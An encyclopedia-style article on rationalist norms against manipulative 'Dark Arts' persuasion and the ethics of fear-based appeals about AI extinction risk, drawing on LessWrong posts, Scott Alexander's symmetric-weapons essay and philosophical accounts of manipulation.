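# Rationalist norms against "Dark Arts" persuasion and the ethics of emotional appeals about AI risk

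## What LessWrong means by the Dark Arts, and why it distrusts political persuasion

On the internet forum LessWrong, "Dark Arts" means persuasion, of other people or of oneself, that works through deception, manipulation or the exploitation of bias. The forum is the main gathering place of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who study how to reason well and who worry about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. These two interests can conflict. A member who thinks AI may kill everyone has a strong reason to frighten the public about it, but may hold back after years of learning to distrust emotional persuasion. Members disagree about whether such frightening appeals are honest warnings or manipulation.

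The people who run LessWrong describe it as a community "dedicated to improving human reasoning and decision-making". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and essayist, founded it in 2009 as an offshoot of the group blog Overcoming Bias. Much of the site's vocabulary comes from his essays on probability and cognitive bias. He also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers expect human extinction if AI development continues on its present course.

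Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the institute's argument in *The Problem*. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do anything a human can, and progress has no reason to stop at the human level. Systems far above that level would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. A system that pursued the wrong goals and outclassed humanity in every capacity would be lethal. Bensinger and colleagues still think governments could prevent this. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, who has put the risk once at 10% over twenty years and once above 50%. Others dispute the prediction, including the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay on "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

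Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument to general readers in September 2025 with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A year later Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a follow-up post with the same title, gave away 1,000 electronic copies and urged readers to send them to friends and family because "we need all hands on deck". Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, which teaches its readers to be suspicious of persuasion, and he is now campaigning to persuade the public, so it matters exactly which kinds of persuasion the forum distrusts.

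### Three definitions

LessWrong's members have rewritten their wiki's entry on the Dark Arts several times. An older version, LessWrong's *Dark arts*, defined the term as rhetoric crafted to exploit cognitive biases, the systematic errors of human judgment, so that a person irrationally accepts what the persuader wants. It described such rhetoric as especially common in sales, politics and religion. Under this definition, the fault lies in the method, so a car dealer who first quotes an absurd price to make the next one sound low is practising the Dark Arts even if the car is a good buy.

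Later editors moved away from this. The revision history of LessWrong's *Dark Arts* includes an intermediate version about techniques that violate ordinary standards of moral or epistemic goodness, and an editor's blunt note that the definition was wrong. The current entry, LessWrong's *Dark Arts*, instead refers to deceiving or manipulating people, including oneself, into beliefs "for non-truth-seeking reasons". It says these techniques may exploit bias, but that is no longer part of the definition. One editor also deleted "bad" from the phrase, saying the definition did not need it, so the entry now describes the practice without formally condemning it.

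According to the same entry, some members use the term only for techniques that work equally well for true and false beliefs. These are symmetric methods, while techniques that work better for true beliefs than for false ones are asymmetric methods.

The same act can count as Dark Arts under one of these definitions and not under another. Suppose a doctor shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung. The photograph probably works through a bias, since one vivid image sways most people more than a table of death rates, so it would count under the older definition. But the doctor deceives nobody and wants the patient to believe something true, so she may well be innocent under the current one. The same photograph might also alarm a patient just as much about a harmless habit, and if so, the method is symmetric however honest the doctor is. A sincere and frightening talk about AI raises the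 same difficulty.

The editors also count self-deception as a Dark Art, and they quote a LessWrong post on "Dark rationalist" productivity techniques such as wilful inconsistency. They worry that broadcast advertising and slide presentations may leave an audience no time to think of a reply, and that unfamiliar technical vocabulary can have a similar effect. The complaint about vocabulary would also apply to many talks about AI that make no appeal to fear.

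Both versions of the entry end by imagining a technological singularity, a period of runaway technological change, in which persuasion techniques shade into mind control. The editors call this scenario paranoid and dystopian, but note that serious discussion of it "has persuasive potential in itself", for example in steering research money towards "guaranteed Friendly AI" and away from neuroscience or ordinary AI research. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's own project to build AI that reliably acts well towards humans. The scenario concerns mind control, not extinction, and the editors accuse nobody of bad faith. Still, they had noticed that a frightening story about AI could raise money for their founder's field whether or not it was true.

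### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

The community's distrust of political argument goes back to an essay older than LessWrong. In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that among early humans, politics determined who got mates, wealth and allies, and being on the wrong side of an argument could get a person killed. He concludes that people who argue about the minimum wage today are relying on instincts that evolved for much higher stakes. He treats this history as obvious and offers no evidence for it, though his description of partisan reasoning could be accurate even if the history were wrong.

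The essay's central claim is that in politics, as Yudkowsky writes, "Arguments are soldiers." Once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to help the enemy, and admitting a flaw in an ally's argument feels like betrayal. Scientists who weigh evidence evenly at work can stop doing so as soon as an issue becomes partisan. Yudkowsky does not mention the Dark Arts here, but the connection is close, because a partisan who repeats an argument to help their side does so for a reason other than its truth, often without noticing.

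Yudkowsky's main example is a puzzle that AI textbooks use to illustrate nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion already drawn. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? The two rules give opposite answers, and a reasoning program needs some way to handle the conflict. Any pair of conflicting generalisations would have served. Yudkowsky suspects that whoever wrote the puzzle could not resist a dig at Republicans. He thinks the dig distracted readers from the logic and could make Republican students feel unwelcome in the field.

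He therefore advises people making a point about science or reasoning to avoid examples from current politics. If the point is about politics in general, he suggests using Louis XVI as the example. People who have to discuss a live dispute, such as attempts to ban evolution from school curricula, should do so, he says, without blaming the entire Republican Party, even if the party deserves it.

Yudkowsky calls politics an important domain in which individuals should use their rationality, but a terrible one in which to learn or discuss rationality unless everyone present is already rational. "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical," he writes, and he does not ask for Wikipedia's kind of neutrality either. The essay mentions artificial intelligence only as the field the Nixon puzzle comes from, so anyone who cites it against a public campaign on AI risk is extending it well beyond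 its subject.

Many readers extended the advice in "Politics is the Mind-Killer" anyway. According to Raemon (2021), *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, written by a member of the team that runs LessWrong, people remembered the title, forgot the advice, and passed on something close to "politics == boo". The site ended up with a vague norm against politics altogether, and by 2021 its moderators allowed political posts but kept most of them off the front page. thomblake (2012), *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, had already complained of the same drift. LessWrong's wiki entry *Mind-killer* defends the broader norm on the grounds that governments enforce the outcome of political disputes by force, which turns discussion into the management of conflict, and that partisans may come to the site looking for recruits.

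The main objection on LessWrong is to how people used the slogan "politics is the mind-killer". Bensinger (2014), in *Politics is hard mode*, quotes Miri Mogilevsky, who admired much of the essay but kept seeing its title used as an eye-rolling dismissal of anyone who cared about politics. Mogilevsky added that tribal behaviour is hardly confined to politics, and pointed to psychologists who had taken sides over failed replications. The word "politics" is also very broad. Many people would apply it to a woman describing her experience of mostly male meetings, though people at those meetings might badly need to hear what she says. Bensinger added that people tend to see the status quo as apolitical and objections to it as political, which makes a ban on politics hard to apply fairly. Yudkowsky replied that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been a better name for what he meant.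 Bensinger proposed saying "politics is hard mode" instead, a phrase from video games that conveys difficulty without insulting the person who hears it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known bloggers, defended the old slogan in the comments. He thought "hard mode" sounded like a dare. People who fail at a video game know they have failed, he argued, but someone whose judgment politics has ruined can spend a lifetime believing that everyone else is wrong. He also cited 2014 figures from his own blog, where posts on race and gender had a median of about 8,000 page views and his most inflammatory political posts about 16,000, roughly five times what posts on rationality drew. These figures are good evidence that politics attracts attention, but little evidence of how well people reason once they arrive, and they do not address Mogilevsky's complaint about condescension.

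In a smaller exchange under thomblake's post, one commenter argued that treating arguments as soldiers can be perfectly sensible. The commenter's example was a crowd starting to wonder whether some birds are a sign from Jupiter against throwing heretics to the lions. Someone who wants the heretics to live should praise the omen and keep quiet about whether the evidence supports augury. Another commenter agreed that a person trying to change society should not antagonise allies, but warned that someone who defends an ally's false claim in public may come to believe it. Neither claimed that such an argument was honest; the first was discussing whether it works, and the second how using it affects the speaker.

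By 2025 the question had become practical, because members of the community were donating to election campaigns. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, Raemon (2025) describes giving $7,000 to Alex Bores, a politician with a record of passing AI legislation, and asks how rationalists could build a political bloc without compromising their own standards. As part of the answer, Raemon suggests that some people rally donors and voters while others evaluate candidates and watch the bloc itself for corruption, because rallying often takes "a mindset that is more Mindkiller-y". Raemon wants LessWrong to stay mostly on the evaluating side, and is wary even of a post that gathered support for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

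### Symmetric and asymmetric methods

Yudkowsky's essay explains how politics distorts participants' reasoning. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander (2017) gives a different reason to distrust rhetoric, which applies even when the speaker is right and reasons well. He was answering Tim Harford, who had suggested that compelling stories and documentaries might succeed where facts fail, and Nathan Robinson, who had recommended rhetoric and emotional appeals to the American left after Donald Trump's election.

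Alexander grants that these methods work, but objects that they work for anyone. A public health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and survived thanks to research the company paid for. If both sides have good film-makers, he expects the two films to be equally convincing whatever the facts are. Emotional speeches likewise served both Martin Luther King's good ends and Hitler's bad ones. Alexander calls such methods symmetric weapons and counts violence among them. A side that relies on them can at best "win by coincidence", when it happens to have the better speaker.

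Logical debate is his example of an asymmetric weapon. When everyone involved is charitable, intelligent and wise, the side that is right can produce stronger evidence and cite more experts. He concedes that these conditions "may or may not ever happen in real life". Even his minimum standards are demanding, since both people must want the conversation, respect each other, stick to one subject and have no audience to play to. His evidence that debate works is also modest. Some Trump supporters told him that his essay against Trump was the best they had read, but several of them added that they would vote for Trump anyway. Two research teams provide a better example. They had reached opposite results on whether correcting people's errors makes them cling to those errors harder, then designed a larger study together and found that correction generally does not have this effect.

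Alexander also does not rule out symmetric weapons. He writes that people should use them, if only because their opponents will, as long as they do not mistake them for a long-term solution. *Great Product, Lousy Marketing*, a LessWrong post that defends marketing true ideas, goes further and calls the Dark Arts a necessary evil. Alexander's appeal to the long term is hard to apply to AI, because a person who expects superintelligence within a few years may doubt that there is time to wait for a long-term solution. He admits that patient debate is "too slow and uncertain for a world that needs more wisdom now".

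A method can also be asymmetric in the wrong direction, a point that LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* credits to Davis Kingsley. Television advertising favours people with money, and very long meetings favour people with free time. The property that matters for belief is whether a method succeeds more often when the claim is true, which is narrower than Alexander's usual framing of "good guys" and "bad guys".

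Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, then learns that a film about it persuaded a typical viewer. Suppose also that the film would persuade 60% of viewers whether the claim is true or false. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 200 are true and 800 are false. Films of this kind would persuade the viewer of 120 of the true claims and 480 of the false ones, so 20% of the 600 claims the viewer was persuaded of would be true. The viewer's conversion is therefore no evidence about the claim, and the person should still give it a 20% chance of being true.

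Now replace the film with an argument that persuades 30% of people if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. It would persuade the listener of 60 of the 200 true claims and 80 of the 800 false ones. Sixty out of 140 is about 43%, so the credence should more than double. In the notation of probability theory:

P(true | persuaded) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.43

How much successful persuasion should change the listener's credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the rate of success for true claims divided by the rate for false ones. This ratio is 3 for the argument and 1 for the film. Failure to persuade is also evidence, so if the argument doesn't convince the listener, the credence should fall to about 16%. A campaigner would still be tempted to use the film, because it persuades twice as many people as the argument does even when the claim is true.

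The example assumes that the success rates are known, but nobody has measured them for films or arguments about AI. It also treats the viewer's reaction as the only new evidence. A real film may contain facts that a careful viewer can check, and those facts can justify a change of mind even if the film's overall power to persuade does not. The example also covers only one person's reaction. If the same misleading scene persuaded a thousand viewers, their reactions would not be a thousand separate pieces of evidence. Finally, the calculation does not include emotion. If frightening films about real dangers persuaded more people than equally skilful films about imaginary ones, film would also be an asymmetric method, which is roughly what someone who thinks fear can be rational would hope to find.

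## When fear fits the facts and when it manipulates

LessWrong's best-known defence of strong feeling is Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Feeling Rational*. In it, he rejects the popular idea that reason opposes all emotion and says he knows of no theorem that requires him to look "ice-cold and expressionless". He judges an emotion by the belief behind it, because people's feelings depend on what they believe about the world. For example, a man who dreams that his dead brother is alive will be happy until he wakes up. The sadness that follows is the rational emotion because, unlike the happiness, it doesn't rest on a mistake.

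Yudkowsky also applies this test to calm, which he counts as an emotional state that needs the same justification as any other. Suppose an iron is coming towards someone's face. Their fear is a mistake if they wrongly believe the iron is hot, and their calm is a mistake if they wrongly believe it is cool. The essay isn't about AI, but the same reasoning applies. If MIRI's argument is right, a researcher who is calm about it is mistaken, and if it is wrong, a reader who is terrified by it is mistaken.

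Yudkowsky gives two standards in the essay without separating them. An emotion can be irrational because the belief behind it is false, or because the person reached that belief by a bad method. If someone studies the evidence carefully, concludes that AI is very dangerous and turns out to be wrong, their fear is irrational by the first standard but not by the second. Yudkowsky seems to prefer the second. The choice matters for predictions that nobody can check yet, because people can already examine each other's reasoning.

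The economist Robin Hanson agreed in the comments that strong emotion can be appropriate, but thought people were wise to expect more bias where emotions run stronger. He wanted better ways of telling biased emotions from unbiased ones. His objection is compatible with Yudkowsky's definition, since a fear can fit the facts and still make the frightened person's next judgment worse. Yudkowsky told another commenter that emotions may help people find out what is true through their role in perception, but that their role in motivation should not affect what people believe. A parent's fear of fire is a good reason to test the smoke alarm, but it does not make a fire more likely.

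In *Generalized Hangriness*, Wentworth (2025) describes what he sees as the usual rationalist attitude to emotions. A "hangry" person feels that everyone around them is being inconsiderate, then eats and finds that the anger no longer seems justified. Wentworth treats an emotion as a claim that can be true or false, and holds that even a false one carries information, in this case that the person needs food. He admits that people can use this idea to brush off a valid complaint, but only for about twenty minutes, because the angry person can eat something and see whether the anger remains. Someone who panics about AI at two in the morning may likewise learn mostly that they need sleep, but fear of AI can't be tested as quickly.

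A different objection is that emotions cannot fit or fail to fit the facts, and can only help or hinder. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a LessWrong post written against Yudkowsky's essay, gives the example of sadness about a high P(doom), the community's shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The sadness may make a person worse at reducing the danger and tempt them to believe in a lower number. One reader replied that people who avoid the number to keep from being sad may end up working on the wrong things.

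The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting when its object really has the features the emotion attributes to it, and to the right degree. Fear is fitting, then, when the thing feared is dangerous enough to warrant that much fear. Whether the fear is useful or morally good to feel is a separate matter. They imagine a rich friend who is generous until he suspects that someone envies him. His touchiness is an excellent reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions less enviable. Similarly, sadness about AI could be fitting even if it harms a researcher's work or would be wrong to provoke in a child.

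### The missing-mood argument

If great fear fits a belief in likely extinction, people who state the belief cheerfully invite suspicion. The economist Caplan (2016), in *The Missing Moods*, made this kind of suspicion a general test, which compares the mood a reasonable supporter of a position would have with the mood its actual supporters show. He argues that a reasonable supporter of a war would grieve for the civilians it was going to kill, but the hawks he has met are angry or boastful, and some laugh. He takes this as a strong reason to doubt their view, though not as proof against it. He also thinks listeners are right to trust a calm speaker over a hysterical one, which complicates citing him in favour of visible terror.

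Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, applied the test to AI in *Musk's non-missing mood* (2021). He reported that he and his colleagues had spoken to many machine learning researchers who gave a 5%, 15% or even 40% chance that AI would destroy civilisation within a few decades, yet many of them did not seem upset or seem to be doing anything about it. He contrasted them with Elon Musk. When the podcaster Joe Rogan raised the subject, Musk stared at the table, took a deep breath, and said that he had warned everyone for years and nobody had listened.

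Muehlhauser's complaint about inaction is stronger than his complaint about mood. Readers suggested innocent explanations for the calm. People's anxiety tends to return to its usual level within months even after terrible news, and some researchers may have been upset at first, found nothing useful to do and put the matter out of mind. But another reader pointed out that AI researchers can stop their work or switch to safety. Musk's case also shows that visible distress doesn't guarantee good judgment. He helped found OpenAI, which one LessWrong commenter considered a questionable way to make AI safer.

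Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has applied the argument to LessWrong itself. Her organization campaigns for an international treaty to pause developing the most advanced AI. In 2026 she told the podcaster Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that she had expected LessWrong's members to be thrilled when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. Instead she found "a suspicious missing mood" and more enthusiasm for critiques of the book than for the book itself. She concluded that the community "wasn't really about saving the world" and had come for the technical subject matter.

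Elmore also criticizes effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and overlap heavily with the rationalists. When she asked early on why nobody was warning the public, she says, people told her that the subject sounded weird, that raising it would make the community look bad, and that they should just fix the problem themselves. She suspects that some now own shares in AI companies and hope those companies will win. Elmore thought street protest supplied the missing mood, because it answered anyone who wondered why nobody was in the street if the danger was so great.

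According to Shapira, the LessWrong team replied that the book was great and that members were interested in it, but that the site exists to bring out new information and its readers already knew what Yudkowsky thought. This is plausible, since Raemon, a member of that team, was wary of promoting the book there but still gave money to a politician because of AI. A member could also fear AI but think the book argued badly. Elmore's observation is better evidence that LessWrong dislikes promotion than that its members do not care.

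The missing-mood test also becomes less reliable once people know about it. One LessWrong commenter accepted that people who work on AI risk will sometimes freak out, but did not want this to become something every researcher had to signal. If an audience trusts only people who look distressed, calm people have a reason to fake distress, and the audience can then infer much less about what people believe from how they look.

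The charge can also put pressure on people who assess the risk differently. In a debate among effective altruists about pausing AI, some readers thought an opponent of a pause should have shown more sympathy for the other side. A commenter replied that the opponent expected a pause to bring catastrophe closer, and so had no reason to be sad about opposing one. The commenter warned that complaints about mood can push people towards one side of a factual dispute, and would keep the test for clearer cases, such as someone who gleefully announces that Lithuanians are genetically bad at chess. Elmore's judgments of sincerity have not always been reliable. She once accused a critic of her tone of threatening not to care about AI danger, and another participant pointed out that the critic had worked on a project promoting the kind of grassroots lobbying she wanted.

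### Causing fear in other people

A person whose fear is justified may still wonder whether it is acceptable to frighten others. LessWrong members discussed this years ago while arguing about the phrase "Dark Arts". One commenter suggested that the phrase was itself slightly manipulative, since "dark" makes people dislike the practice before they hear any argument against it. Another answered that there is nothing wrong with feeling emotions that match reality, and "similarly nothing wrong with promoting such emotions in others".

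The first commenter objected to swaying a person's decision through the connotations of a metaphor rather than through consequences or the person's existing principles, and said that emotion was beside the point. On this view, the method would be faulty even if the listener's dislike were entirely deserved, because the word gave no reason for the dislike. Asked what harm this did, another commenter listed some practical problems. Exploiting the biases of a colleague called Bob might get two useful things done instead of one, but Bob could no longer check whether either was worth doing, and a rival might find it easier to make him undo them. The first commenter accepted the point about losing a check but was not convinced by the one about the rival.

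According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. The first definition is hard to make precise. If bypassing reason means that the target does no reasoning at all, the definition covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them. If it means any influence that is not strictly rational, the definition includes graphic warnings about texting while driving, which are not obviously manipulative even when viewers learn nothing new from them. Philosophers could count some emotional appeals as rational persuasion, but they would then have to say which ones, and that was the original problem.

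The trickery account is more definite about fear. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Fear should rest on true beliefs and draw attention to a danger only as much as the danger matters to the decision at hand. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In one of his examples, a man reminds his partner that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to resist him in an argument about where to spend the holidays. Her worry may be justified, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. A campaigner who brought up human extinction to win an argument about AI and copyright would be doing much the same.

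For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer thinks is ideal for the other person, even if the influencer is mistaken. Just as someone who sincerely says something false has not lied, someone who sincerely tries to produce a fitting emotion has not manipulated anyone, even by vivid and non-rational means. His example is a person who describes starving children in detail so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. By this standard, a speaker who believes AI will probably kill everyone does not manipulate an audience by trying to make them as afraid as that belief warrants.

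The standard applies equally to reassurance. An executive who privately thinks AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone, but tries to make the public feel perfectly safe, would be manipulating people by trying to make them less afraid than the executive thinks the facts justify.

On this account, a racist who sincerely believes in a racial threat does not manipulate anyone by spreading fear of it. Noggle accepts this, but says that such a person is guilty of something else and may be worse than a manipulator. A sincere adviser can likewise be pushy or cruel without manipulating anyone. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which a speaker manipulates by causing a faulty emotion, whatever the speaker thinks of it. Under that standard, judging whether a frightening talk about AI is manipulative requires first deciding how dangerous AI is.

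Speakers can use Noggle's version to work out what to examine in themselves, but it makes accusing others difficult. The accuser would have to know how much fear the speaker thinks is appropriate, how afraid the speaker thinks the audience already is, and what effect the speaker expects to have. Noggle therefore recommends that people feel guilty about their own manipulation before blaming others for theirs.

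The "Daisy" advertisement is a harder case. Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran it against Barry Goldwater in the 1964 presidential election. In it, a young child is counting flowers when a nuclear bomb goes off, and the narrator hints that Goldwater might well start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, finds it difficult to see anything deceptive in the appeal to fear, though people often cite the advertisement as a perfect example of political manipulation. Under his 1996 account, whether it was manipulative would presumably depend on how likely Johnson's staff really thought a nuclear war was.

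Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account "fails where it matters most", partly because nagging and similar pressure need not trick anyone. He has proposed elsewhere that manipulators are negligent, in that they pick a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons to the other person. A campaigner who believed everything in a frightening film, but chose it only because it did well with test audiences, would be manipulating people on Klenk's account but not on Noggle's.

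Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who seems justified in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. A person who expects human extinction could use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything. But on one common view, the manipulation still counts against the act even when the stakes outweigh it, so the person should use an honest method if one would work.

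### One appeal in three versions

Suppose a mother tells a public meeting that her six-year-old daughter may not live to grow up because of AI. She believes the chance is 30%. In one version, she gives that figure, explains how she reached it, mentions that many researchers put it much lower, and stays to answer questions. In a second, she says 90%, because 30% did not move her last audience. In a third, she says 30%, but she gives the audience two minutes to sign a petition, with a clock on the screen, and takes no questions.

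The inflated version is manipulation on Noggle's account, since she wants her listeners to be more afraid than she thinks they should be. If the true risk were 90%, their fear would fit the facts, but she would still have manipulated them, just as someone who says what she believes is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. If we used a purely objective standard, we would excuse her because she was lucky, which is a good reason not to rely on that standard alone.

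The tests conflict most over the countdown. The mother is honest about the risk and wants her audience to feel only as much fear as she thinks is warranted, so by Noggle's 1996 account she isn't manipulating them, unless the clock suggests a deadline that doesn't exist. If manipulation includes pressure, she is manipulating them either way. In 2025 Noggle proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment. That would count against her trying to rush the doubters into signing, but it applies less clearly to people who would have signed anyway after a week's thought. LessWrong's wiki editors would probably object too, since they worry about presentations that leave an audience no time to think of a reply.

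The first version looks innocent. The mother is sincere, and if the risk really is about 30%, the fear she causes fits the facts. She may still put some pressure on her audience, because few people will argue with a frightened parent in public. But a second mother who believes just as sincerely that a vaccine will kill her son could move an audience just as much. The personal part of the appeal is therefore a symmetric method, one that can work as well for false claims as for true ones, and its effect on listeners is no evidence about AI. Listeners can, however, check the reasons the first mother gives. If half the room ends up agreeing with her, though, she won't know whether her reasons or her daughter convinced them.

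All of this assumed that 30% was about right. In 2026 Elmore put the figure at 50 to 60%, though she said she doesn't really think in those terms. Pinker, writing the same year, disputed the prediction of doom altogether. If the true figure were 3%, the mother's audience should still worry, but much less than she does. Agreeing on a number would not settle how worried people should be. One reader of Muehlhauser's post argued that people face similar odds of cancer and carry on calmly, so calm about AI is not strange. Someone on LessWrong answered a similar comparison, with old age, by saying that ageing "doesn't kill the world".

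A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay quoted Frederick Douglass's reply to people who told abolitionists to argue more and denounce less. Douglass said there was nothing left to argue, because nobody doubted that the slave was a man. But many people who hear warnings about AI do doubt the central claim, which they would have to believe for fear to be fitting, so a speaker who appeals to their fear also has to give them the argument.

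## Persuading the public about AI risk without deceiving it

A campaigner with a true claim still has to compete with people spreading false ones. *Great Product, Lousy Marketing*, the LessWrong post that calls the Dark Arts a necessary evil, compares rationalists who reject them to a pacifist who wants to end violence by disarming the police. Other people will exploit biases whatever rationalists do, so refusing to exploit them mainly handicaps true ideas. One commenter wrote that "if we don't exploit these biases, someone else will".

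The post quotes a narrower exception that Yudkowsky had allowed. If an eloquent speaker has already obscured an issue, someone who wants to inform people may have to be eloquent too, but "no more, no less" than the first speaker. He regretted that such a good excuse existed. This limit is hard to keep, since each side in a dispute tends to think the other started it.

Robin Hanson replied to the post that anyone who persuades people this way must presume a great deal about their own superiority, and gives up the chance to learn from the listener. Another commenter imagined someone who is sure that cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) cannot work, and who uses the Dark Arts to talk people out of it. If cryonics does work, the persuader has killed them while expecting to do only good. The comparison with the police fails here because a court can tell a police officer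 that they shot the wrong person, but the people best placed to correct this persuader have stopped thinking about the evidence.

There was also the practical objection that someone who gets better conclusions but keeps the same biases can lose those conclusions to the next manipulator. The post's defender replied that this was still better than having only bad ideas.

LessWrong members returned to the subject in 2019, with AI as the example. One thought that some people would reject the whole idea of dangerous AI if they heard that it made work on climate change look less valuable, and was willing never to make that comparison in front of them. Another objected that this was marketing, and that the same procedure would help Coca-Cola win over people loyal to Pepsi, because it gets around people's psychological defences instead of treating them as equals. The objector wanted writers to give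 people material to think with and not try to control what they conclude. Many readers of a public post know things its author doesn't, and they can only correct the author's reasoning if they can see it.

The objector conceded that going around someone's defences might be right when the other person is not an equal in reasoning. Someone pointed out that, by LessWrong's standards, this describes most of the public. The objector replied that there should be more leeway in a conversation with one person than in writing addressed to the world. A third member's instinct was to allow more leeway with a large audience, because it lacks the time that two people talking have to clear up misunderstandings. This member suggested a more useful rule, that a speaker may leave something out because people would misunderstand it, but not because they would understand it and turn against the speaker's policy.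 A campaigner who thinks that a pause in AI development would delay new medicines would therefore have to say so.

The objector had also said that people who can't follow the argument don't matter, and asked whether anyone planned to solve the problem by lobbying Congress. In 2024 a reader replied that this was now part of the plan.

### Simple messages and large movements

If campaigners need the public, they need an honest message for people who will never read a technical argument. One LessWrong member proposed appealing to the caution people already practise in their own lives. The message would be that the issue is complicated, that the listener understandably doesn't want to study it, and that society should therefore be more careful for now. The member did not consider this lying or manipulation, and thought it could count as Dark Arts only under a very broad definition of the term.

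Appealing to ordinary caution is honest as long as the speaker believes caution is the right response. It is weaker as an asymmetric method, one that works better for true claims than for false ones, because opponents of vaccines and nuclear power make the same appeal. Ordinary caution also requires some reason to think the danger is real. Parents keep bleach away from a toddler because they know it is poisonous, but the public knows nothing comparable about superintelligence.

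A participant in a LessWrong discussion about AI advocacy was more pessimistic, and put the share of advocacy campaigns with good epistemic standards at about 0%. Nobody in the discussion produced a count to support that impression, but the reasoning behind it is better. Campaigners on AI risk might want to ally with copyright holders or with unions worried about jobs, and allies usually expect some endorsement of their positions. Any sizeable movement will also contain many people who say things its founders think are wrong. Another participant asked why anyone should involve the public when researchers and governments already knew about the problem, and blamed popular environmentalism for entrenching opposition to nuclear power. That argument depends on researchers and governments acting without pressure.

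One contributor to PauseAI's global organisation tried to build such alliances, hoping that people who joined over jobs or copyright would later take the risk of extinction seriously, much as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral ones. The contributor gave up after about a year. The organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with 80,000 members, had shared PauseAI's material, but nobody acted on it. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

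The contributor now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does. When its members protested against Google DeepMind for breaking commitments made at the Seoul AI summit, they mentioned extinction on their signs, in their speeches and even in a comic sketch. This approach is more candid, because new recruits learn at once why the organisers are there. But the contributor's view of what works is based on one person's experience with a handful of campaigns.

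### Outrage and courage

An effective altruist argued that the public often won't believe a dire warning about extinction unless the speaker is visibly outraged. Yudkowsky had spent two decades explaining the danger fairly calmly, and people kept telling him that if he believed it he would be angrier. Listeners may take a calm speaker to be trolling them or running a thought experiment. This argument turns the missing-mood test into advice for speakers. The effective altruist admitted that most of the people a speaker stirred up would never understand the argument about AI risk, but thought the same was true of about 98% of politics and saw no time to teach everyone machine learning.

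One reader replied that they were less inclined to believe angry people, and worried that crowds of outraged supporters who couldn't defend the position would make it look foolish.

tcelferact, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, was more concerned about despair. Posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die" were so hard to read that tcelferact was visiting the forum less, and suspected that some authors were spreading their own stress without meaning to. The suggested remedy was for authors to ask themselves what they wanted readers to do, and to make sure they had a good answer.

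tcelferact's example of success was Yudkowsky's article in TIME magazine in March 2023, which was "emotionally harrowing, but with a clear call to support certain political initiatives". Yudkowsky had written that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He asked for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, and wanted governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The airstrikes then drew much of the outrage. His defenders replied that states routinely back international agreements with force. By naming an action, Yudkowsky gave frightened readers something to support, but he also gave critics something easier to attack than his argument.

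The first person to reply to tcelferact wanted the forum to put truth ahead of its emotional climate wherever the two conflicted. tcelferact had asked for less distress, but the same principle applies equally to outrage. Under it, a speaker can be furious and accurate, but has to tone down the fury if it makes them less accurate. tcelferact largely agreed, and was wary of a proposal to let users filter out pessimistic posts, because it would hide only the bad news. Geoffrey Miller, another participant, thought that anger at least moves people to act together, while despair leaves them waiting for disaster. He acknowledged that anger also feeds tribalism and can lead to violence.

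In a 2025 LessWrong post, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger", Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, urged people who worry about AI, including those who work in policy, to say what they actually believe. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they are more likely to take extinction seriously if the speaker treats it as a plain, serious danger instead of mentioning it with embarrassment. This part of the advice describes a symmetric method, because a confident manner can help a false claim as much as a true one. But saying what they believe also makes speakers more honest. A policy adviser who privately fears extinction but talks only about deepfakes is hiding the main reason for their advice from officials, who then can't examine it.

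### Experiments on frightening messages

Psychologists have tested fear appeals for decades, mostly on health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who received the more frightening message were on average 0.29 standard deviations closer to its recommendation than people in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means that a random person who received the more frightening message would be closer to its recommendation than a random person from a comparison group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

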